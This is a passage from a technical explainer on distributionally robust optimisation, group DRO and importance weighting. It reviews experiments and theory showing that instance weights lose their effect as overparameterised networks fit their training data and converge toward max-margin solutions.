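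For two classes, a limited model and finite data, they prove a weaker result. Any solution that DRO can converge to is also one that ERM can converge to with a *steeper* loss, which penalises large errors more. A steeper loss can move the decision boundary of a small model, so DRO and ordinary ERM may still give different classifiers. But nothing directs the change towards minority groups, and the steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The objection applies to classification, where training and testing use different measures of error. In regression, where both often use the same loss, DRO can provide the intended robustness, though outliers remain a problem.

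Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to letting each example have its own weight. They propose sorting the examples into groups and giving each group a single weight, so that raising the weight of a misclassified example also raises the weight of correctly classified examples in its group. In their tests of linear models on Adult, a dataset of census records, the ordinary test error was 15.3% for ERM and 15.4% for DRO with free weights. Under the worst shift in class proportions within a set limit, both had an error of 30.4%. DRO with one weight per class had a higher ordinary error of 18.7%, but an error of only 19.1% under the shift.

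### Group DRO

*Group DRO* takes this idea to its limit by allowing every possible mixture of the groups. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, the uncertainty set contains all distributions $\sum_g q_g P_g$ with non-negative weights $q_g$ that sum to one. The loss under such a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst mixture therefore puts all of its weight on the group with the highest loss, and the objective becomes

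$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

The worst-group error rate is 100% for the background classifier and 10% for the bird classifier, so group DRO selects the bird classifier.

The obvious way to minimise this is to find the worst group at each step and train only on that. But a small batch gives a poor estimate of the group losses, and the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability with an earlier method of this kind. Their algorithm instead adjusts the group weights gradually. It starts with equal weights, then repeats four steps:

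1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; (x,y)))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y))$.

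The second step raises the weight of any group it samples, but it does so faster for groups with high losses. The third step then lowers the weights of the other groups. In practice, the researchers used batches of examples rather than single ones. The extra computation added less than 5% to the training time.

A variant of the algorithm updates all groups at once from their average losses, as in the version given by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.5, the weights start at 0.5 each, and the step size is 1. The new weights are

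$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.2}}{0.5\,e^{0.2}+0.5\,e^{1.5}} \approx 0.21, \qquad \frac{0.5\,e^{1.5}}{0.5\,e^{0.2}+0.5\,e^{1.5}} \approx 0.79.$$

If the losses stayed the same for another update, the weights would be 0.07 and 0.93. Normally the second group's loss would start to fall, because the gradient now comes mostly from that group.

If the losses are instead 0.001 and 0.002, the second group's loss is still twice the first's, but the update depends on the difference, so the new weights are 0.49975 and 0.50025. It would take about 1,300 such updates to reach 0.21 and 0.79. Losses this small are typical of a network that fits every training example, so each group DRO update hardly changes the weights when training loss is close to zero.

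Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges if the loss is convex in the parameters. This means that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never runs below the graph. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss after $T$ steps and the lowest one possible, using the average of the parameters over all steps. With $m$ groups,

the expected gap is at most

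$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{40\,(G^2 + B^2 \log m)},$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the loss, and $G$ is the limit on the size of the parameters times the limit on the steepness of the loss. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The number of groups matters even more, since going from 4 groups to 64 requires at least 256 times as many steps for the same bound. A linear classifier with cross-entropy loss satisfies the convexity condition, but a deep network does not. When the algorithm draws its examples from a fixed training set, the guarantee also concerns only the training loss, not the accuracy on new examples.

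### Could fixed weights do the same?

For convex losses, training from the start with the group weights that the algorithm ends up with gives essentially the same model. Sagawa and colleagues show that, if the sets of allowed parameters and distributions are also convex and compact (closed and bounded), the DRO solution minimises the average loss under some fixed distribution in the uncertainty set.

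Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and two groups with losses $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta-1)^2$. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, with group losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Group DRO gives $\theta = 2/3$, where both losses are about 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same solution, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem or something equally difficult. They can't be computed from group sizes, because they depend on how quickly each group's loss changes with $\theta$.

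For losses that are not convex, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common data points and one parameter. At a compromise value of the parameter, the larger of the two losses is 0.6. Two other values each suit one data point and give the other a loss of 1.0. Minimising the maximum loss therefore selects the compromise, but minimising the weighted loss selects one of the other two values, whatever the weights. For example, if each of those values gives the point it suits zero loss, the better of the two has a weighted average of at most 0.5, while a compromise with two losses of 0.6 has a weighted average of 0.6.

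Networks are not convex, so only experiments can show how much this matters in practice. Sagawa and colleagues also included group DRO in their tuned comparison of ERM and group-balanced sampling ("upweighting" in the table).

| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
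| | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement over ERM comes from balancing the groups, and group DRO adds another 3 to 6 points. Judging by the reported standard errors, this extra gain is fairly uncertain, at about 2 standard errors on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. On both datasets, group DRO also had an additional setting to tune, which allows for the poorer generalisation of small groups.

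The difference on MultiNLI is much clearer, at 13 points. Fixed weights emphasise the rare negation groups no matter how well the model classifies them, whereas group DRO shifts weight away from a group once its loss falls below that of the others. This probably explains why group DRO avoids the drop in accuracy that upweighting caused.

### Wrong groups and changing groups

Group DRO protects only against changes in the mixture of the defined groups. Suppose a researcher divided the Waterbirds images by label and by whether the bird faces left or right. If direction had nothing to do with background, about 95% of the examples in every group would be majority examples. The background classifier would then be about 95% accurate in each group, so group DRO would not favour a classifier that relies on the bird.

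A less extreme error does less damage. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, replacing gender with whether the person wears lipstick and four irrelevant attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). With hair colour, these make 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender and 37.8% for ERM with the same regularisation. Because lipstick is a close substitute for gender in photographs of celebrities, this shows that group DRO tolerates an imprecise attribute and some superfluous ones, but not what happens when the relevant attribute is missing.

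Group DRO's guarantee also depends on whether the groups are defined partly by the label. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe a system that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site deliberately selected its training notes, which made mentions unusually common there, and they become rarer once the site switches to its normal flow of patients. Group DRO offers no guarantee against this shift if each site is a group, because the contents of a group have changed. If the groups are instead combinations of site and label, only their proportions have changed, provided that the notes within each combination remain similar.

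*Group-conditional DRO*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2021, handles imperfect groups by reweighting examples within each group as well as the groups themselves. A minority within a group on which the model performs poorly can therefore gain weight even if it has no group label of its own. However, this restores some of the freedom to reweight individual examples that a divergence ball allows, and with it the risk of emphasising mislabelled ones.

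Even correct groups can change internally. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not be representative of such birds, and reweighting them cannot produce a species that is not among them. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, therefore let the examples themselves move. Their uncertainty set has two levels:

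$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{\sum_{g} \beta_g Q_g :\ \beta_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\ W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \text{ for every } g\right\}.$$

The weights $\beta_g$ allow any mixture of groups, as in group DRO. The distance $W_\infty$ is a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, every example can move by at most $\epsilon_g$. The researchers measure this distance in the network's last hidden layer, where nearby points should represent similar content, and do not allow labels to change. They set $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ so that examples in small groups can move further. For example, $\epsilon_g$ is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

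The algorithm adds one operation to group DRO. It first shifts the example's hidden representation a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls it back if it has moved further than $\epsilon_g$. It then updates the group weight and the parameters using the loss at the shifted point. This minimises an upper bound on the intended objective, since some shifted points may not correspond to any real image.

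To test the method, Jo, Kim and Chae changed one minority group in each dataset. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set, but all wore them in the test set. Compared with the original dataset, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group DRO and from 90.4% to 72.1% for the new method. The new method was less affected but still lost 18 points.

In the shifted version of Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl, such as mallards, and the test images only seabirds, such as gulls. Despite the shift, both methods had higher worst-group accuracy than on the original dataset, with 91.7% for group DRO and 93.7% for the new method. The researchers attribute this to three landbird species that the original dataset wrongly labels as waterbirds. After they corrected those labels, worst-group accuracy on the unshifted data was 94.1% for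 group DRO and 95.1% for the new method, so the change of species did lower accuracy for both. The correction alone raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 3.5 points, about as much as its advantage over upweighting in the earlier comparison.

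## Experiments in which the effect of weights fades over training

Importance weighting and group DRO both act through the loss, and a large network can bring its loss close to zero on every training example. To test how importance weights affect such networks, Byrd and Lipton trained networks with very different importance weights and tracked their predictions for much longer than usual. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but most of this effect had disappeared by the end.

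### Cats and dogs

The main experiment used a training set of 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers reduced the weight of one class in steps of a factor of two, down to 1/256. Including unweighted training, this gave 17 settings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each setting, they trained a convolutional network from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs.

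If the training loss weights mistakes on dogs far more heavily than mistakes on cats, a network should classify doubtful images as dogs. Byrd and Lipton therefore measured the share of images that each network classified as dogs among test images of cats and dogs, test images from the other eight classes, and 1,000 images of random noise. The other eight classes and the noise show how a network divides up inputs unlike its training data, though neither label is correct for them.

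In the early epochs, the share of images classified as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights for any of the three kinds of image. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85% whatever the weights.

Two networks can classify the same share of images as dogs and still disagree about which ones, so the researchers also compared individual labels. They combined the nine runs of each setting by majority vote and found that on average 82% of the 17 settings agreed on the label of a test image. Among runs that differed only in their starting point, 78% agreed. Changing the weights therefore seems to matter no more than changing the starting point.

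The comparison somewhat favours this conclusion, because a majority vote removes much of the chance variation between runs. If each run had a 78% chance of classifying a particular image as a dog, a majority vote of nine runs would do so about 97% of the time. The weights may therefore still have had a small effect.

A more basic objection is that even a perfect classifier would ignore the weights, since a photograph of a cat shows a cat under any weighting. To address this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, which should make the weights matter a great deal. An image of a dog then has the label "cat" 5% of the time, so if errors on the label "cat" are weighted more than 19 times as heavily as errors on the label "dog", predicting "cat" minimises the expected weighted loss. At 256:1, the ideal weighted classifier would call every image a cat. The networks fitted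 the flipped labels instead, and the weights again had little effect on the share of images they classified as dogs.

### How long the effect lasts

Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text. They trained BERT on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), where the task is to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. At first, the share of pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases depended on the weights, but the shares for different weights converged as training continued.

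Practitioners typically fine-tuned BERT for 3 or 4 epochs, but the runs with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 to converge, so the weights would still have had much of their effect at the usual stopping point. In all of the experiments, convergence was slower with more extreme weights, and the shares began to converge only long after the network had classified every training example correctly.

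In an experiment with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the researchers gave one class a different weight from the other nine, both in training and in calculating test accuracy, to imitate a test set with different class proportions. Weighting improved accuracy at first, but the benefit shrank as training continued, and some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle. An earlier study of shifts in class proportions found good results with weighting but trained for only 10 epochs, so its findings are compatible with the effect fading later.

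### Penalties, normalisation, dropout and deleted examples

Byrd and Lipton then varied the training method to see what would preserve the effect. An *L2 penalty* adds the sum of the squared parameters, times a coefficient, to the loss. With a coefficient of 0.001, the share of images classified as dogs still depended on the weights after 1,000 epochs.

Byrd and Lipton's explanation is that a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making its parameters larger. As the parameters grow, the examples closest to the decision boundary come to dominate the loss, and the class weights lose their influence on where the boundary lies. A penalty on large parameters stops this growth, but the effect of a given class weight then depends on the penalty's strength, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose a strength that would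 produce the intended effect.

*Dropout* sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero during training, in this case with a probability of one half. Practitioners often use it for regularisation, as they do an L2 penalty, but it does not keep the parameters small. Byrd and Lipton therefore expected it to behave differently from the penalty. With dropout, the effect of the weights faded as in ordinary training. This supports their explanation, since the penalty evidently did not help merely by regularising the network.

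*Batch normalisation* fits the explanation less well. It rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread within each batch. In a residual network (ResNet) with batch normalisation, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but the effect faded when the researchers removed the normalisation. Rescaling cancels the growth of parameters in every layer but the last. Because the last layer's parameters and the outputs still became large, Byrd and Lipton suspect that batch normalisation works by a different mechanism from the penalty, which they don't identify.

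Deleting training examples had a lasting effect, unlike weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the networks assigned more images of every kind, including noise, to the larger class. Giving the smaller class a higher weight did not restore the balance. They suggest that the solution may depend only on where the training examples lie, not on how many lie in each place. Weighting leaves every example where it is, whereas deletion can remove the examples that determine the position of the boundary. They conclude that discarding data from the larger class may be an alternative to weighting if the training set is large enough.

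### Later replications

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated several of these experiments with three runs per setting and weights up to 128:1. On cats and dogs, the networks converged after about 230 of 500 epochs. They then predicted "dog" for half of the cat and dog images, about 30% of the images from other classes, and almost none of the noise. An L2 penalty again preserved some of the weights' effect, and dropout did not.

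Vo also compared a model that can fit its training data with one that cannot, using two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. Logistic regression, which draws a straight line, still favoured the class with the higher weight after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated the crescents completely, and its final boundary did not depend on the weights. Similarly, reweighting points on a parabola changes the straight line that fits them best, but not a curve that passes through all of them.

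When Vo removed up to 15 out of every 16 training images of one class, weighting failed to correct the imbalance, as in the original study. Adding an L2 penalty made no difference. This conflicts with Vo's own result for classes of equal size, where the penalty preserved the effect of weights. Vo suspects that the different sizes of the training sets may be responsible and calls for more experiments.

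Vo's last experiment comes closest to the problem of spurious features. The task was to tell animals from vehicles when the ratio of cats to dogs (or cars to trucks) differed between the training and test sets. Weighting brought no clear benefit, but test accuracy was only about 50% with or without it. The task should be easy, so the low accuracy probably indicates a fault in the set-up, and the result is not evidence about weighting.

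Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, looked more closely at the early phase of training. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, large classes from small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

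They explain the order with a simplified model that has a squared loss and no real inputs. Each training example has its own freely adjustable vector in place of the features a network would compute. The time the model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's *singular value*, a measure of how strongly the distinction appears in the table of training labels. A distinction between large classes involves more examples, so it has a larger singular value and the model learns it sooner.

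Let $R$ be the ratio of the class sizes, $T_{\min}$ the time at which the model learns the first distinction, and $T_{\max}$ the time at which it learns the last. The relative delay is

$$\frac{T_{\max}-T_{\min}}{T_{\min}} = \sqrt{R}-1 \ \text{ without weights}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1}-1 \ \text{ with weights},$$

where the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of class size. For $R = 10$, the last distinction takes 3.2 times as long as the first without weights, but only 1.13 times as long with them. However large $R$ becomes, the second figure never exceeds 1.41. The model reaches the same solution in both cases, since it has enough parameters to fit every label exactly. The weights change only the order and speed of learning.

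The model predicts the order correctly but not the timing. If the first distinction takes 40 steps, it predicts the others at about steps 54 and 126, but they appeared at steps 150 and 183. This mismatch is unsurprising, because the real network used a different loss and training algorithm. Practitioners therefore cannot use the formula to decide when to stop training.

### Group DRO with standard settings

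All of these experiments except Vo's unsuccessful last one weighted whole classes. The share of images classified as dogs also does not show which features a network uses. A network that ends up ignoring its instance weights does little harm if it was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, but on Waterbirds it could return to using the background as a shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with the same networks, standard settings and long training as in their ERM runs. The settings included a small L2 penalty and batch normalisation for the image network, and dropout for BERT, but the networks still fitted nearly all of the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

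| Dataset | Epochs | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 300 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 50 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 20 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

The two methods' average test accuracies were also within half a percentage point of each other on every dataset. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a network with almost no loss on any training example is close to optimal for both objectives. The difference between the groups appears only on new examples, which neither objective includes.

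They conclude that group DRO did not improve worst-group test accuracy. This is true of CelebA, and the gain of 0.7 points on MultiNLI is too small to mean much. But on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. The Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land. If this was the worst group for both networks, the choice of test images would give the difference a standard error of about 2.5 points, much too small to account for the gain. Differences between training runs might explain part of it, but the researchers do not report how large those were.

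On Waterbirds, group DRO kept some of its benefit even after the network had fitted the whole training set. Batch normalisation is another possible reason for this, since Byrd and Lipton found that it preserved some of the effect of weights, but the CelebA network also used it and gained nothing from group DRO. Group DRO may also have led the Waterbirds network to learn more about the birds early in training, while the losses were still large, and the network may have retained some of what it learned.

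### Falling worst-group accuracy in fine-tuned models

The experiments by Sagawa and colleagues compare networks at the end of training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tracked worst-group accuracy from epoch to epoch in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network, ConvNeXt-V2, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on online comments from CivilComments. They balanced the classes by weighting the loss (*upweighting*), drawing examples from both classes equally often (*upsampling*), or discarding examples from the larger class until both were the same size (*class subsampling*).

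Balancing the classes can also help minority groups. In CelebA, for example, blond men are a small part of the smaller class, blond people, so giving that class a higher weight also raises the weight of blond men.

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under both upweighting and upsampling collapsed during training, until it was no better than without balancing. Upsampling produced the same collapse on CelebA with two other families of image networks. The researchers trained for a long time to make sure that the networks converged, using about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. They note that stopping training at the right moment appears to prevent the collapse.

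LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class. With upsampling on CelebA, each photograph of a blond person appears 5.7 times as often as each photograph of a non-blond person. Over 20 epochs, a network would train on each photograph of a blond man about 67 times. This explanation fits well with the fading effect of weights, since raising a photograph's weight changes little once a network has memorised it.

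The collapse came within 20 epochs on CelebA, whereas Vo's networks took about 230 epochs to converge on the cats and dogs dataset. But CelebA is much larger, so 20 epochs amount to about 102,000 parameter updates, compared with about 144,000 for Vo's 230 epochs. The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor guide to how long weights will keep their effect.

Waterbirds did not show the collapse. Its classes are less imbalanced, with a ratio of 3.3 landbirds to each waterbird, against 5.7 on CelebA and 7.9 on CivilComments. Class subsampling was the harmful method on Waterbirds, because it cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, where the larger class has no small minority group, subsampling did best, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

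The researchers also tried a mixture, which discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. This repeats the smaller class less often than full upsampling and keeps more of the larger class than full subsampling. It did better than all three simple methods on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not match subsampling. The best ratio varied between datasets, but the researchers could choose it without group labels, because selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same ratio on all three datasets as selecting by worst-group accuracy.

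These results disagree with those of Idrissi and colleagues, who found that class-balanced sampling slightly outperformed Just Train Twice. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, since Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose their settings, while their own study kept to standard ones. Without group labels, a practitioner who watches only average accuracy could easily miss the decline in the worst group's accuracy.

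LaBonte and colleagues compared pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and about 100 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising with network size, even among networks that fitted the whole training set. On CivilComments, it fell slightly once the networks were large enough to fit the whole training set. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger networks were no better in the worst group, and sometimes did worse.

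## Why the weights drop out of the final solution

Suppose a model has zero loss on every training example. Losses are never negative, so this model minimises the weighted loss

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

for every choice of non-negative weights $w_i$. It also minimises the group DRO objective, because the largest of several zeros is zero. Conversely, if all the weights are positive and some model can reach zero loss, every minimiser must have zero loss on every example. All positive weightings therefore have exactly the same minimisers. Sagawa and colleagues used the same argument to explain their results for group DRO with standard settings.

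Unlike a positive weight, a weight of zero removes the example, so the solution can misclassify it. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that deleting examples had a lasting effect while weighting them did not.

An overparameterised model usually has many solutions with zero loss, which can give different predictions on new examples. All of them minimise the objective equally well, so the one that training reaches depends on where it starts and which path it takes. The *implicit bias* of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data. Instance weights can affect the final solution only if they change this bias.

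*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) recounts a related result from 2000, when Shimodaira showed that importance weights may have no effect if the model is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true relation between input and label. With enough data, ordinary unweighted training is then the best choice. That result concerns large samples, whereas the zero-loss argument applies to any training set that a model can fit.

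### Squared loss

In their 2022 paper, Zhai and colleagues begin with a linear model, $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, that has more parameters than training examples. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Everything in front of $x_i$ is just a number, so each step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights change the multiples but cannot add a new direction. However long training lasts, the total movement $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ remains such a sum.

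If the inputs are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), training can reach only one point that fits all $n$ examples. This is because the $n$ multiples of the inputs must satisfy $n$ equations, which have a single solution. So if the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that point, whatever the weights were and even if they changed during training.

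In a small example, the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ both have a target of 1. Any parameter vector of the form $(1-s,\,1-s,\,s)$ fits both examples. Training that starts from zero can only reach vectors of the form $(a,\,b,\,a+b)$, and the only one of these that fits is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. This is also the solution closest to the starting point.

The weights do affect the path the parameters take during training. Under *gradient flow*, where the steps are so small that the parameters move continuously, weights of 10 and 1 give approximately $(0.45, 0.10, 0.55)$ at time 0.2, while weights of 1 and 10 give $(0.10, 0.45, 0.55)$. In each run, the model has nearly fitted the example with the larger weight but is still wrong by about a third on the other. With further training it fits both examples, and both runs end at $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.

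Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The researchers point out that the final model still depends on the training examples and the initial parameters, so more data or a better pretrained model could improve it even though reweighting cannot.

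### Logistic loss and the max-margin classifier

The argument must change for cross-entropy, because the loss never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, further training makes its parameter vector grow without limit, but the predicted labels depend only on the vector's direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this direction for linear models. They assume that some linear model classifies every training example correctly, that the step size is small enough, and that the loss has an exponential tail, meaning that it shrinks like $e^{-m}$ when the margin $m$ is large. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ does. The parameters after $t$ steps are then

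$$\theta^{(t)} = \hat\theta\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\|\theta\|^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The vector $\hat\theta$ points in the same direction as the *max-margin classifier*, the unit-norm separator with the largest minimum margin over the training examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows far more slowly than $\log t$ in the exceptions. The parameters therefore converge in direction to the max-margin classifier from any starting point.

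The weights drop out because the loss has an exponential tail. With the loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is an example's margin, the size of the example's gradient is proportional to $e^{-m}$. Suppose two inputs of similar size have margins of 1.0 and 1.5 when the parameter vector has length 1. At length 2, the margins are 2 and 3, and the example with the smaller margin has a gradient 2.7 times as large. At length 10 the ratio is 148, and at length 20 it is about 22,000. As the parameter vector grows, the examples with the smallest margins, called *support vectors*, come to determine its direction almost entirely.

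An importance weight can only delay this, because

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

When the loss has an exponential tail, multiplying it by $w$ has the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from the margin. In Waterbirds, the inverse-frequency weight of a waterbird on land is 62 times that of a landbird on land, and $\log 62$ is about 4.1. Training therefore treats the waterbird's margin as 4.1 smaller relative to the landbird's. This makes a big difference when margins are around 5 but very little when they are around 500. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* notes that the earlier studies in which weighting had no effect on neural networks all used losses with exponential tails.

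### Two points with weights of 10 and 1

The smallest useful example has two training points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with the label +1. Give them weights of 10 and 1, and use the exponential loss, so that the weighted loss is

$$L(\theta) = 10\,e^{-\theta_1} + e^{-\theta_2}.$$

The margin of the first point is $\theta_1$ and that of the second is $\theta_2$. Under gradient flow from zero, each coordinate changes independently:

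$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} = 10\,e^{-\theta_1}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt} = e^{-\theta_2}.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $e^{\theta_1}$ shows that $e^{\theta_1}$ grows at a constant rate of 10. Since it starts at 1, it equals $1+10t$ at time $t$. The same steps give $e^{\theta_2} = 1+t$, so

$$\theta_1 = \log(1+10t), \qquad \theta_2 = \log(1+t).$$

By symmetry, the max-margin classifier gives both coordinates equal size, which corresponds to an angle of 45° from the first axis. With equal weights, the parameters would point in that direction from the start. With weights of 10 and 1, they approach it slowly:

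| Time $t$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Ratio $\theta_1/\theta_2$ | Angle | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 3.46 | 16° | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.91 | 4.62 | 1.50 | 34° | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 11.51 | 9.21 | 1.25 | 39° | 0.0002 |
| 10 billion | 25.33 | 23.03 | 1.10 | 42° | 0.0000000002 |

The difference between the coordinates rises towards $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and levels off, but both coordinates keep growing, so the difference becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of each.

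The model labels a new input at $(-1,\ 1.4)$ as +1 if $1.4\,\theta_2$ is larger than $\theta_1$, which means the ratio must be below 1.4. At time 100 the weighted model still labels it −1, but by time 10,000 it has switched to +1, the label unweighted training would have given from the beginning.

If the first point has a weight of $W$ instead of 10, the ratio is approximately $1 + \log W/\log t$ at large $t$. It falls to 1.25 at about $t = W^4$, which is 10,000 for a weight of 10 but 4.3 billion for a weight of 256. This matches Byrd and Lipton's observation that more extreme weights took longer to lose their effect. However, their networks settled within 1,000 epochs even at 256:1, much sooner than the example suggests. This may be partly because they measured predicted labels, and an input far from the decision boundary gets its final label long before the boundary stops moving.

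### How quickly the weights lose their influence

Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost every separable dataset, the distance between the model's direction and the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/t$. The weights can therefore still affect the direction when the training loss is close to zero. In the two-point example, the weighted loss is 0.0002 at time 10,000, but the direction is still 6° from its limit.

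The researchers saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003. Validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Validation loss rose because the growing parameters made the network more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Anyone who stops training when validation loss starts to rise will therefore stop well before the limit the theory describes.

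Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, asked how weights affect the speed. For linear models and separable data, they show that weights leave the final direction unchanged, and they give a bound on the remaining distance. With weights $w_i$ that sum to one, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}.$$

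Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable smallest margin, and $M$ limits how extreme the weights are. The numbers $p^*_i$ also sum to one and show how much each example contributes to the max-margin classifier. They are zero for every example that is not a support vector. The remaining term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) = \sum_i p^*_i \log\frac{p^*_i}{w_i},$$

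which measures the mismatch between these contributions and the weights. In the two-point example, both points contribute equally, so $p^* = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Equal weights give a divergence of zero, while weights of 10/11 and 1/11 give 0.55.

The bound suggests that large weights on examples near the final decision boundary speed up convergence, and Xu and colleagues found this effect in a small experiment. But faster convergence is useful only if the researcher wants the max-margin classifier. Inverse-frequency weights are instead meant to make minority groups count equally, and rare examples do not necessarily lie near the boundary.

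The proof also has a gap. Its last line bounds the square of the distance, so by itself it only shows that the distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. A separate argument in the same proof, modelled on one by Soudry and colleagues, supports the faster rate of $1/\log t$ but does not address the divergence. The gap does not affect the conclusion that the weights drop out, but it makes the exact role of the mismatch less certain than the published formula implies.

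Xu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a network's error under a target distribution. If the network classifies all training examples correctly, the main term is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}+1}}{\gamma\,\sqrt{n}},$$

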